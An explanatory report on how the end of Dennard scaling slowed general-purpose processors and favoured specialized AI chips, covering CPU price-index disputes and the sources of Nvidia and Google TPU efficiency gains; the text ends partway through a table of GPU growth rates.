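# Market size and the economics of specialized chips after the end of Dennard scaling

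## Why shrinking transistors stopped making every program faster

A general-purpose processor, such as the central processing unit (CPU) of a laptop or server, is a chip that runs any program reasonably well. A specialized processor does a narrower range of calculations faster or with less energy. Both cost money to design, and the economics of specialized chips is largely about when a narrow design earns that money back.

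Until the mid-2000s, general-purpose processors improved so quickly that a specialized chip rarely kept its lead for long. Then the improvement slowed and specialized chips spread, most visibly in artificial intelligence. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) links these changes in one economic argument.

In 1969 the Japanese firm Busicom asked the newly founded Intel for a chip that would only run a calculator. Intel instead built the 4004, a general-purpose programmable processor, and left the calculator's functions to software. A chip designed only for calculators would have been faster and used less power, but Intel could sell the 4004 to anyone, and any improvement to a general-purpose chip helped all its buyers at once. For the next three decades, most of the improvement came, directly or indirectly, from making transistors smaller.

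### Dennard scaling

A transistor is an electrical switch. A processor computes by flipping its transistors on and off in time with a clock, and each flip uses a little energy, which ends up as heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints their results, and the arithmetic is short. Divide every length by a factor k, and divide the voltage by k too. Then:

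- Each transistor is k times shorter and k times narrower, so k² times as many fit on the same area.
- Each transistor switches k times faster, so the clock can run k times faster.
- The energy of one flip is proportional to the capacitance (how much charge the circuit holds per volt) times the voltage squared. Capacitance falls by k and voltage squared by k², so the energy falls by k³.
- Power is energy per flip times flips per second. The energy is k³ lower and the flips come k times faster, so power per transistor falls by k².

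Under Dennard scaling, shrinking each transistor's dimensions by a factor of k fits k² times as many transistors into the same area and cuts the power each one draws to 1/k², so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

Each new process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, typically shrank transistor dimensions by a factor k of 1.4. For example, if a chip had 100 million transistors, ran at 2 GHz (two billion clock ticks a second) and drew 50 watts, a chip of the same size one node later would have 196 million transistors, run at 2.8 GHz and still draw 50 watts. Its transistors could make about 2.7 times as many flips per second for the same electricity and roughly the same manufacturing cost. The faster clock, which was part of that gain, sped up old programs without anyone rewriting them.

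Chipmakers never followed Dennard's rule exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues point out in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that chipmakers held the supply voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. They could do this because they had just switched to CMOS, a style of circuit that draws power almost only while it is switching. After that they lowered the voltage in step with size, but raised clock speeds faster than Dennard's rule allowed, roughly doubling them each generation instead of multiplying them by 1.4. Heat per unit of area rose about thirtyfold. The National Research Council put the practical limit of air cooling at around 130 watts per chip. The fastest processors were close to that limit by the early 2000s, so there was almost no room for more heat when the voltage stopped falling.

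### When the voltage stopped falling

Supply voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage and is supposed to block current below it. Some current always leaks through, because electrons in a warm chip have a spread of energies and a few have enough to get over the barrier. Lowering the threshold increases the leak exponentially, by about a factor of ten for every 100 millivolts. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, where the leak was too small to matter. At 300 millivolts it would be 100,000 times larger. The National Research Council found that by the 90-nanometre node, leakage was adding noticeably to the power consumption of the whole chip.

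Shrinking the transistor doesn't solve this problem, because the spread of energies depends on temperature. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Dennard had noted the problem in the 1974 paper. Designers also can't just lower the supply voltage and leave the threshold voltage alone, because transistors slow down as the gap between the two narrows.

So take the same step of k = 1.4 again, this time with the voltage fixed.

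| After one shrink, k = 1.4 | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per flip | × 0.36 | × 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Heat per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 |

The imaginary chip now needs 98 watts. If the cooling can remove only 50, its designers can run half of the chip at 2.8 GHz and leave the other half switched off, or run all of it at about 1.4 GHz. Either way, it does roughly 1.4 times as many flips per second as the old chip, compared with 2.7 times under Dennard scaling. Once power is the limit, flips per second can rise only by the factor that energy per flip falls.

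Supply voltage in real chips fell, but by less than Dennard's rule required. González (2018), in *Trends in Processor Architecture*, put the long-run fall at about 15 percent per generation, compared with the required 30 percent. By the arithmetic above, heat per unit of area therefore rises about 40 percent with each generation if clock speeds keep rising with transistor speed.

Clock speeds did not keep rising. In 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the next version of its Pentium 4, and brought its first dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to power problems at 90 nanometres. IT World Canada reported that an Intel spokesman denied engineering or manufacturing difficulties were the reason and said dual-core chips made more business sense. The two explanations are compatible, since a chip can be manufacturable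 and still run too hot to be a good business. Hachman (2004) reported in *Intel Cancels 4-GHz Pentium 4* that Intel also gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4 that October. The Pentium 4 line peaked at 3.8 GHz. The first desktop Core 2 Duo, from Intel's second line of dual-core desktop chips, reached only 2.67 GHz, according to Ghose (2024) in *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures*. Later multicore chips reached high clock speeds again, but speeds no longer doubled every generation.

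A core is a complete processor, and a fast, elaborate core tends to use more energy per instruction than a simple one. The National Research Council cites a comparison of two Intel designs that adjusts for differences in manufacturing technology. The Pentium 4 was about 6 times faster than the older i486 but drew 23 times the power, so it used about four times the energy per instruction. Several simple cores on one chip can therefore do more work per watt than one elaborate core, provided there is work for all of them.

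Extra cores speed up a program only if its work can be divided among them, and often it can't. If a fraction f of a program can be split among n cores and the rest has to run in sequence, the program speeds up by 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n), which is Amdahl's law. For a program that is 40 percent divisible, two cores give a speedup of 1.25, four give 1.43, and a million would give no more than 1.67. A program that nobody has rewritten to run in parallel gains nothing from a second core. So from about 2005, smaller transistors still helped some programs a great deal but many others hardly at all.

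### Moore's law continued

Transistors kept getting smaller despite this. Moore's law is the trend of transistor counts per chip doubling about every two years, whereas Dennard scaling describes how fast and how hot the transistors run. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described a doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to every two years.

People often conflate Moore's law with Dennard scaling. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019), a workshop report from the Computing Community Consortium, criticized the popular press for using "Moore's law" to mean denser chips, faster clocks and cleverer designs all together. It dated the end of Dennard scaling to 2005 but considered Moore's law still valid in 2019. *Arch2030* (Ceze, Hill and Wenisch, 2016) described an emerging consensus that transistors would stop shrinking within six to nine years. In 2024, Ghose still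 illustrated the trend with processors released as recently as that year.

After 2005, designers kept getting more transistors than they could power at once, and engineers call the idle part "dark silicon". If part of a chip has to sit idle anyway, designers lose little by using it for a specialized circuit that does one job very efficiently and stays off the rest of the time.

### From general to specialized

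Processors range from general to specialized, with the CPU at the general end. Much of its area is used to handle unpredictable programs, with memory caches that keep recent data close by, circuits that predict the next instruction, and circuits that reorder instructions to avoid waiting.

The graphics processing unit, or GPU, is more specialized. It was designed to draw images, where the chip can compute the colour of each pixel mostly independently of the others. A GPU therefore works on many small tasks at once, and when one stalls waiting for memory, it switches to another. This works well for calculations made of many similar, independent pieces, but badly for a long chain of dependent steps. Chips for neural networks, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit, are more specialized still, and the most specialized chips run a single algorithm, such as those that mine Bitcoin. The calculator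 chip that Busicom wanted also belongs in this last group.

A GPU is specialized compared with a CPU, which is how Thompson and Spanuth treat it, but it is general compared with a Bitcoin chip, because it can also draw video games, run physics simulations and train neural networks. The success of GPUs is therefore weak evidence that a chip built for one algorithm would succeed.

An AI chip is any processor specialized for the parallel matrix arithmetic of neural networks, including GPUs sold for that purpose. These chips are used for training and inference. Training builds a model by running through a huge body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference runs the finished model, once for every question or image a user sends. Ceze and colleagues wrote in 2016 that training jobs of a week to a month were common, and that developers hoped many later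 uses of the model would justify the training time. A halt to training new frontier models would remove one source of demand for AI chips, but demand for inference would remain at least as long as people kept using existing models.

### Fixed cost, variable cost and the argument

A fixed cost is one the maker pays once, however many chips it sells. For a chip this is mostly the cost of designing it, verifying that the design works and preparing the factory to print it. A variable cost comes again with every chip: the silicon, the packaging, the testing. The National Research Council estimated in 2011 that a typical single-purpose design cost $20 million to $50 million before the first sale. Suppose a design costs $30 million and each chip then costs $100 to make:

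- 10,000 chips: $3,000 of design cost + $100 = $3,100 per chip.
- 1,000,000 chips: $30 of design cost + $100 = $130 per chip.

The silicon is identical in both cases, and only the number of buyers differs. General-purpose chips have always had the advantage in number of buyers, because every kind of user shares the cost. Ceze and colleagues observed in 2016 that specialized designs had succeeded commercially only in enormous markets such as video games and video playback on phones.

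Sharing the bill also had an effect over time. Sales of general-purpose chips paid for better ones, better ones attracted more buyers, and those buyers paid for the next round. Thompson and Spanuth argue that this loop can run backwards. Their argument, extended to the case of AI, comes down to five premises:

1. **General-purpose chips have slowed.** Since Dennard scaling ended, they have improved much more slowly than before. Thompson and Spanuth put the gain in performance per dollar at 48 percent a year in 2000–2004 and under 10 percent a year since 2008.
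2. **Specialization gives a large jump on suitable tasks.** The jump happens once, when a user switches. The slower general-purpose chips improve, the longer the lead lasts.
3. **The jump pays only above a certain market size.** A specialized design has to sell enough chips to repay its fixed cost. Slower general-purpose progress lowers that number without removing it.
4. **Specialization starves general-purpose computing.** Users who leave take their money with them, general-purpose chips improve more slowly still, and more users leave. This is the fragmenting cycle.
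5. **AI-specific gains depend on AI demand.** Buyers of AI computing pay for improvements that help neural networks and little else, such as arithmetic on very short numbers. If that demand fell, or if developers halted frontier training, those improvements would stall.

The claim about AI demand requires that the market-size threshold be large and that a large share of AI chip progress be something only AI buyers would pay for. A better process node would not count toward that share, because it also helps phones and laptops, and their buyers would still want it. The claim does not depend on the fragmenting cycle, because AI chips could lose their funding whether or not losing theirs ever held CPUs back.

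## How much general-purpose processors have slowed

"CPUs have slowed" can mean that new chips no longer run a single program much faster, no longer do much more total work, or no longer provide much more computing per dollar. All three measures improved quickly before about 2005. Since then, growth in single-program speed has slowed the most, and growth in whole-chip throughput has slowed less. Economists disagree about how much more performance a dollar buys.

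### Speed and throughput

Most of the evidence on speed comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that publishes standard sets of test programs. Its integer tests (SPECint) include video compression and gene-sequence search. Its floating-point tests, which do heavier mathematics on numbers with fractional parts, include weather prediction and fluid dynamics. SPEC gives each chip a "speed" score for how fast it finishes one task and a "rate" score for how much work it completes when running several copies of a task at once.

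Thompson and Spanuth take their SPECint figures from the standard textbook on processor design, by John Hennessy and David Patterson. In these figures, performance grew 52 percent a year from 1985 to 2005, doubling about every 20 months, and 22 percent a year after that, doubling every three and a half years. Hennessy and Patterson's figures for later years are lower, at 12 percent a year from 2011 to 2015 and about 3.5 percent from 2015 to 2018, a rate at which doubling takes 20 years.

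The economist Kenneth Flamm worked from the test results for Intel's desktop processors and separated speed from throughput. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, reports these yearly growth rates:

| Period | Speed, integer | Speed, floating-point | Throughput, integer | Throughput, floating-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% | 64% | 62% | 72% |
| 2000–2004 | 33% | 34% | 47% | 40% |
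| 2005–2012 | 17% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2013–2016 | 17% | 24% | 24% | 25% |

Growth in integer speed had already fallen from 58 to 33 percent before Intel gave up on ever-faster clocks, so the slowdown around 2005 was less sudden than the figures of 52 and 22 percent suggest.

Flamm's 17 percent for 2013–2016 is also well above Hennessy and Patterson's rates for similar years. The two series cover different sets of chips. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) also point out in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that SPEC's speed test allows a single task to be split across several cores. A program that can't be split would have gained less than the speed score implies.

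Throughput is often a better guide to the economics of specialized chips than single-program speed, because the highly parallel tasks that suit most of these chips can also use all the cores of a CPU. The users most likely to switch were therefore leaving CPUs whose throughput still improved by about 25 percent a year up to 2016. That was less than half the rate of the late 1990s, but much faster than the improvement in single-program speed.

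More recent chips continue both trends. AMD reported that its Zen 5 cores of 2024 did 16 percent more work per clock cycle, on average, than its Zen 4 cores of 2022. The top desktop models of both generations peaked at 5.7 GHz, so a single program sped up by about 8 percent a year. AMD's largest server chip, meanwhile, went from 32 cores in 2017 to 192 in 2024, a rise of nearly 30 percent a year. Its rated power rose from 180 to 500 watts over the same period, so the number of cores per watt only about doubled, and much of the extra throughput came from giving each chip more power and cooling.

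### Firms whose software could not use more cores

In spring 2002 Intel was still telling developers that its processors could reach 10 GHz. Companies that had bought or written software on that assumption had little time to adapt when clock speeds stalled. Thompson, in *Moore's Law goes Multicore*, used the surprise as a natural experiment. He followed Swedish firms from 2001 to 2007, combining detailed data on the software they used with a survey in which computer scientists assessed its parallelism, or how well a program can divide its work among processors. If faster computing makes firms more productive, those with parallel software should have gained productivity relative to the others once processors began adding cores instead of speed.

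Before 2005, firms with more parallel software were no more productive than other firms. After Intel switched to multicore chips, their productivity grew faster. By 2007, total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used) was growing 0.75 percentage points faster at a firm whose software parallelism was one standard deviation above average. Thompson divided the firms into thirds by how parallel their software had been in 2001. Productivity in the top third grew 2.5 percentage points more than in the bottom third over the whole period, and all of the gap opened after the switch.

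These numbers come from a preliminary draft, and they measure the gap between two groups of firms, not the total loss to firms when clock speeds stalled. Every firm kept some benefits of smaller transistors, such as larger on-chip memory, so Thompson calls the estimate a lower bound on what Moore's law was worth to firms. Firms with parallel software may have been better run in some other way that began to matter in 2005. However, Thompson found that the two groups had similar productivity before the switch to multicore, and that the effect remained after controlling for firm size and technological sophistication. A later version, *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), also relies on the uneven effects of the switch.

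Firms could recover some of the loss by rewriting their software. The film studio DreamWorks had been doubling the computing power behind each new *Shrek* film. After several years without faster clocks, it rewrote large parts of its animation code to run in parallel, which improved overall performance by 70 percent. Thompson describes the decision as expensive.

### The official price index

None of this accounts for chip prices. A CPU that is no faster than last year's but half the price is harder for a specialized chip to compete with. Thompson and Spanuth take their performance-per-dollar figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' price index for microprocessors, which is meant to adjust for improvements in quality.

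The percentages in the index are falls in price, though Thompson and Spanuth use them as gains in performance per dollar. The two are nearly equal when small but very different when large. If the price of a given amount of performance falls 50 percent, a dollar buys 100 percent more. In general, a price fall of p multiplies what a dollar buys by 1 / (1 − p).

| Period | Yearly fall in quality-adjusted price | Implied yearly gain in performance per dollar |
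|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 48% | 92% |
| 2004–2008 | 29% | 41% |
| 2008–2013 | 8% | 9% |

Taken at face value, the index shows a sharper slowdown than Thompson and Spanuth describe. Their model of when a specialized chip pays off uses improvement rates of 48 and 8 percent.

The index then fell even more slowly, by only 3 percent a year between late 2011 and early 2015, according to Flamm's calculation. The Bureau stopped publishing it in April 2015, apparently to protect confidential data.

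### The dispute over Intel's list prices

Byrne and colleagues think most of this slowdown is measurement error. The index uses a matched-model method, which compares the price of the same chip from one period to the next. It reflects improvements in new chips only indirectly, when the maker cuts the prices of old chips to keep them competitive.

For example, suppose Intel sells a chip for $300 and a year later introduces one that is 50 percent faster at the same price. If Intel cuts the old chip to $200, the index falls by one third. If Intel leaves the old chip at $300, the index does not change, even though a buyer of the new chip pays one third less per unit of performance.

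Over time, Intel became less likely to cut a desktop chip's published price soon after introducing it. Every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year. That fell to about 60 percent of chips introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20 percent of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. Nobody outside Intel knows why, but it may have decided to earn more from its older models, or it may have moved the price cuts into private discounts for large customers. According to one report that Byrne and colleagues cite, Intel's rebates to the computer maker Dell between 2003 and 2007 came to $4.3 billion.

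Byrne and colleagues replaced the matched-model method with a hedonic regression, a statistical estimate of how a product's price depends on its quality. They took 177 Intel desktop chips with published SPEC scores and, for each pair of neighbouring years, fitted this equation:

log(price) = a + b × log(SPEC score) + d × (1 if the price is from the second year, otherwise 0)

The coefficient b measures how much more a faster chip costs than a slower one on sale at the same time. The coefficient d measures how the price of a chip with a given SPEC score changes from the first year to the second. For 2011–2012, the estimate of d was −0.45, a 36 percent fall in price. The estimates use only each chip's first four quarterly prices, to limit the effect of unreliable list prices. Linking the yearly changes produced a new price index.

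| Average yearly price change | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| SPEC scores, first four quarterly prices (their preferred index) | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| SPEC scores, all list prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Technical features, first four quarterly prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

Performance that cost $100 in 2009 would cost $78 in 2013 by the official index and $11 by their preferred one. They also built a matched-model index from Intel's list prices alone and got nearly the official result, which suggests that the gap comes from the method rather than the choice of chips.

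They also make a simpler argument. The average list price of newly introduced chips fell 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013 while the chips got faster, so the price of a fixed amount of performance must have fallen by more than 11 percent a year.

Still, a steady 42 percent fall in price doesn't mean that CPUs improved as quickly as before. Fast chips carried a steep premium. In the regressions for 2009–2013, b is around 2.6, so a chip with twice the performance of another cost about six times as much. When prices rise that steeply with performance, even a large fall in the price of a given chip buys only a modest step up to a faster one. Dividing d by b for each pair of years gives a rough estimate of how much more performance the same money bought in a single chip:

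- 2000–2004: about 51 percent more each year
- 2004–2009: about 28 percent
- 2009–2013: about 23 percent

The same regressions show no slowdown in how fast the price of a given level of performance fell, but the performance that a fixed budget per chip could buy grew less than half as fast as before. This second measure is closer to Thompson and Spanuth's model, which holds the price of a CPU constant and lets its performance grow. By this measure, their 48 percent for the early period is about right, and their 8 percent for the later one is much too low. The estimate is rough, since SPEC scores explain a little under half of the variation in prices. A buyer who could spread the work over many cheap chips would also have done better, because a 42 percent price fall would give them 72 percent more performance per dollar spent on chips, before paying for the extra circuit boards and memory.

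Flamm rejects the finding that prices kept falling at the same rate. He built his own hedonic price index, which controls for technical features such as clock speed, number of cores, on-chip memory, power consumption and architecture (the design family a chip belongs to). In his index, the price decline slowed sharply from 2004 to 2006, sped up somewhat after that, and slowed markedly again from 2010. He attributes the difference to Byrne and colleagues leaving out features that affect what a chip costs to make.

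He shows how this could happen with an invented market in which the true price fall is $10. In it, a "turbo" feature adds far more to a chip's price than to its speed. A regression that includes only speed attributes part of that extra price to speed, so it estimates that each unit of speed adds $4.13 to the price, when a faster clock really adds $4 per unit. Then every chip gets 500 units faster. The regression predicts that prices will rise by $2,065, but they rise by $1,990. The estimated price fall is the $75 difference, which is 7.5 times the true figure.

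Flamm's example proves that the error is possible, but the size of the error depends on numbers Flamm made up. Still, the example is a reason to be suspicious of the steep premium in Byrne and colleagues' regressions. If some of what buyers paid for fast chips was for other features, Byrne and colleagues' index would exaggerate the fall in prices as chips in general got faster.

Flamm's method can err in the opposite direction, by understating price declines. Because he controls for architecture, his regression estimates price changes mostly by comparing chips within the same design family. When Intel introduced a faster architecture at the old price, the improvement could be counted as an effect of the architecture, leaving little or no measured price decline. Byrne and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried an index based on technical features. It implied that chip quality hardly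 improved after 2004 and stopped improving after 2010, even though SPEC scores kept rising.

Flamm also compared Intel's list prices with a sample of retail prices and found no significant change in the relationship between the two after 2006. This is evidence against hidden discounts for small buyers, but large computer makers could have received discounts that didn't appear in retail prices. Intel doesn't release sales figures and transaction prices for each model, which would settle much of this.

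An estimate between the extremes seems most likely. Byrne and colleagues cite an undergraduate thesis by Sophie Sun, which used other performance tests and found that laptop processor prices fell 20 to 30 percent a year over a decade, with some slowing after 2010. Price declines also slowed for other kinds of chip. In Flamm's data, the export price of Korean DRAM, the main working memory of computers, fell about 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose about 2 percent a year until 2016. These prices don't depend on Intel's pricing policy, so the slowdown can't all be an artefact of Intel's price lists.

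### Cost per transistor

These prices depend on the cost of making a transistor, which is the cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon multiplied by the transistor's area. A new process node usually raises the processing cost per square millimetre and reduces the area. The transistor gets cheaper only if the smaller area more than offsets the higher processing cost.

Flamm reproduces figures that Intel gave its investors for 2002 to 2014. Processing cost per square millimetre rose about 2.5 times, while the area per transistor fell to about 4 percent of its starting value. Cost per transistor therefore fell by almost 90 percent, or between 14 and 22 percent a year depending on the node. Flamm notes that the area shrank by exactly the same percentage at five nodes in a row, and suspects that Intel was drawing a trend line instead of reporting measurements.

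Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips but pay others to make them, all complained publicly that their costs had stopped falling as they used to. Around 2012, chip designers began to report that transistors at the 20-nanometre node cost more than before. A marketing director at Samsung, which makes chips for other firms, said the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometres. Thompson and Spanuth note that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) disagreed, saying its costs were still falling at the historical rate. Some of the estimates that showed rising costs probably included the one-time cost of designing the chip, which would explain part of the disagreement.

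New nodes also took longer to arrive. Intel introduced one about every two years until 2014, but then took around five years to get from 14 to 10 nanometres. Each node may now bring a smaller gain as well. TSMC advertises about 15 percent more transistors per unit of area for a typical chip on its 2-nanometre process than on its previous, 3-nanometre process. If TSMC charged over 15 percent more per wafer (the silicon disc from which chips are cut), each transistor would cost more.

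Slower progress in manufacturing affects specialized chips too, though Thompson and Spanuth argue that it affects them less, because older nodes are often the most economical choice for them. But graphics processors, the most successful specialized chips of the period, depended on new nodes. Nvidia and AMD decided that 20 nanometres wasn't worth the cost, and kept making them at 28 nanometres from 2011 until 2016.

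## Where an AI chip's advantage comes from and how much of it is specific to AI

Nvidia moved its graphics processors to a 16-nanometre process in 2016 and, over the next two years, made them twelve times faster at running neural networks on roughly the same process. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally, charts the rise from 21 trillion to 261 trillion operations a second. The extra speed came from redesigning the chip around the arithmetic of neural networks, and some of that redesign does little for other kinds of computing.

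### What a general-purpose chip spends its energy on

To run one instruction, a processor has to fetch it from memory, decode it, read the numbers it applies to, do the arithmetic and store the result. In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (2011), Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues measured how much energy everything except the arithmetic takes. Their experiment, first reported in 2010, compared a design with four general-purpose processors running a program that compresses high-definition video with a chip that only compresses video.

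The general-purpose design used 500 times as much energy per frame. Each of its instructions took about 140 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The arithmetic in video compression mostly involves small whole numbers of 8 to 16 bits, which needs only a few tenths of a picojoule. Hameed and colleagues then added specialized hardware to the processors in steps:

| Design | Energy saving over the original | Energy compared with the dedicated chip |
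|---|---|---|
| Four general-purpose processors | none | 500 times |
| With parallel units like those in many CPUs and GPUs | 10-fold | 50 times |
| With custom units for each part of the task | 160-fold | 3 times |

The parallel units apply one instruction to 8 to 18 numbers at once, which spreads the energy used to fetch and decode the instruction over more operations. About 90 percent of the energy still goes to overhead, because the arithmetic itself uses so little. The custom units do up to hundreds of operations per instruction. For example, one step of video compression searches for where a block of pixels has moved since the last frame. The custom unit for this step compares 256 pairs of pixels in one clock cycle and keeps the pixels in small memories wired directly to the arithmetic circuits.

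No single overhead explained the gap. Removing the overhead of fetching and decoding instructions would have improved efficiency by less than a third, and removing everything except the arithmetic units would have improved it only 20-fold. To improve efficiency further, the designers also had to fit the arithmetic units to the task.

The size of the gain depends on the calculation. Floating-point arithmetic uses about ten times as much energy as arithmetic on small integers, so overhead is a smaller share of the total and removing it saves less. If a program spends most of its energy reading from memory, a dedicated chip may save hardly anything. Neural networks originally ran on 32-bit floating-point numbers and read a great deal from memory, so they were mediocre candidates for a dedicated chip. They became much better candidates once researchers found that they also work with numbers of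 fewer bits.

### Four savings in a neural network chip

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. One matrix holds the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and another holds the data passing through. Each entry in the result is a long sum of products. The chip therefore repeats one operation, multiply and add, billions of times in an order known in advance.

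The first saving is on instructions. On an Nvidia GPU, by Dally's estimate, fetching and decoding an instruction and reading its inputs costs about 30 picojoules, however much arithmetic the instruction does. (All of these estimates assume an older 45-nanometre process.)

| Instruction | Energy for arithmetic | Energy for overhead | Overhead as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 95% |
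| Four multiply-adds | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 pJ | 30 pJ | 16% |

In 2017 Nvidia introduced a 16-bit matrix instruction, which runs on circuits it calls tensor cores. The instruction multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices, which takes 64 multiply-adds. It uses 140 picojoules, or 2.2 per multiply-add, compared with 31.5 for an instruction that does only one multiply-add. The overhead is far larger on a CPU. Dally cites a measurement of 250 picojoules for an instruction on a phone-class ARM processor, although a 16-bit integer addition itself needs only about 0.03.

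Arithmetic on shorter numbers uses less energy. Long multiplication pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. A 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules, a 16-bit one takes 1.1, and an 8-bit integer multiplication takes 0.2. Area falls even faster, so 27 of the 8-bit integer multipliers fit in the space of one 32-bit floating-point multiplier. Shorter numbers also need less memory and take less energy to move.

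Moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it. Reading a 32-bit number takes about 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit, 50 from a large memory elsewhere on the chip, and 640 from a separate memory chip, which is enough energy for more than 170 multiplications of 32-bit numbers. An efficient design therefore reads each weight once and uses it for as many multiplications as possible before reading the next. CPUs also keep recent data nearby, but their caches have to predict what a program will need, while the designer of a chip for matrix multiplication knows this in advance.

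Finally, an AI chip does thousands of operations at once. This makes it faster but no more efficient, since each operation still uses the same amount of energy. Once power limits a chip, extra multipliers are useful only if each multiplication uses less energy, so parallelism depends on the other three savings.

### Google's first Tensor Processing Unit

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) used all four. It could run trained neural networks but not train them. It had 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit integers in a single grid, which passed numbers from one multiplier to the next instead of returning them to memory each time. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared it with an Intel Haswell server CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU that Google was using in the same data centres. The test programs represented 95 percent of Google's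 neural network inference there.

On average, the TPU was 15 to 30 times faster than the CPU and the GPU, and it did 30 times as many operations per watt as the GPU and 80 times as many as the CPU.

The GPU, Nvidia's K80, was a weak baseline. It was only slightly faster than the CPU at these tasks, despite a much higher peak speed. A GPU does best when it can process many requests together, but Google's users were waiting for answers, so there was no time to collect a large group of requests. The K80 also came before Nvidia's hardware for 16-bit arithmetic and its matrix instructions. The measured gap therefore includes the benefits of both a dedicated design and 8-bit numbers, which Nvidia later adopted as well.

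Slow memory limited the TPU's speed. The chip had to use each weight about 1,400 times per read to keep its multipliers busy, and four of the six test programs fell short. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the GPU's faster memory would have tripled the TPU's achieved speed and raised its performance per watt to nearly 70 times the GPU's and 200 times the CPU's. That memory was an ordinary product that Nvidia was already buying, so a large part of the possible gain was not specific to neural networks.

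### Dally's thousandfold gain

The TPU comparison covers three chips at one point in time. In a 2023 talk, Dally traced ten years of Nvidia's chips, from the K20X of 2012 at about 4 trillion operations a second to the H100 of 2022 at 4,000 trillion. He attributed the thousandfold gain to smaller number formats (16 times), complex instructions (12.5 times), a better manufacturing process (2.5 times) and sparsity (2 times).

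Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and developers can set them to exactly zero with little loss of accuracy if they then retrain the rest. Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have been able to multiply matrices twice as fast when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero.

Dally (2026), in a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, extended the comparison to the Blackwell generation of 2024, which gives a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years. Smaller formats now account for a factor of 32 and the process for a factor of 3. He also counted a new factor of 2 because a Blackwell GPU has two large dies (pieces of silicon) that work as one chip. He gave no figure for complex instructions, but the other factors leave a factor of about 13.

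Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so each factor can be given a share of the total. Number formats, for instance, account for log 16 / log 1,000, or 40 percent, of the thousandfold gain.

| Source of the gain | 2012–2022 | Share | 2012–2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | about 13× | 30% |
| Better process | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
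| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Second die | | | 2× | 8% |
| Total | 1,000× | | 5,000× | |

A better process is a shared gain, because it helps almost any chip. Sparsity of this kind is almost entirely specific to AI, since it requires data that developers can partly delete and then repair by retraining. Most of the savings from number formats are also specific to AI. Graphics needed 32-bit numbers and much scientific computing needs 64-bit, according to Dally, while neural networks tolerate 8-bit or even 4-bit. Complex instructions are harder to classify. Nvidia added matrix instructions for AI, but other programs multiply matrices too, and from 2020 Nvidia offered a 64-bit version that scientists could use. The AI-specific share of the thousandfold gain is 87 percent if these instructions count as AI-specific and 50 percent if they count as shared.

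Both percentages depend on Dally's choice to count only the improvement in performance per watt as the contribution of the process. But the K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the H100 about 80 billion, and most of that elevenfold increase required smaller transistors. Crediting the process with the whole increase would raise its share from 13 to about 35 percent. Dally's choice is defensible, since power limits these chips more than the number of transistors does, but a 2012 process might not have had room for thousands of matrix units. The H100 also draws 700 watts, about three times as much as the K20X, and none of the four factors accounts for that. The factors are round estimates whose product is exactly 1,000.

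### Progress without the change of format

An operation on 8-bit numbers does less than an operation on 32-bit numbers, and Dally's chart counts them as equal. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, object to this practice. The team includes Flamm and Thompson, whose studies of CPUs appear above. They collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted a steady growth rate to each specification separately, using this equation:

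log(specification) = a + β × year

The yearly growth rate is then e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β.

| Specification | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (FP16) | 62% | 1.43 |
| 32-bit speed (FP32) | 51% | 1.67 |
| 64-bit speed (FP64), GPUs with many 64-bit units | 40% | 2.05 |
| 64-bit speed (FP64), GPUs with few | 20% | 3.79 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 |
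| Price at launch | 15% | 5.03 |
| Rated power | 5% | about 15 |

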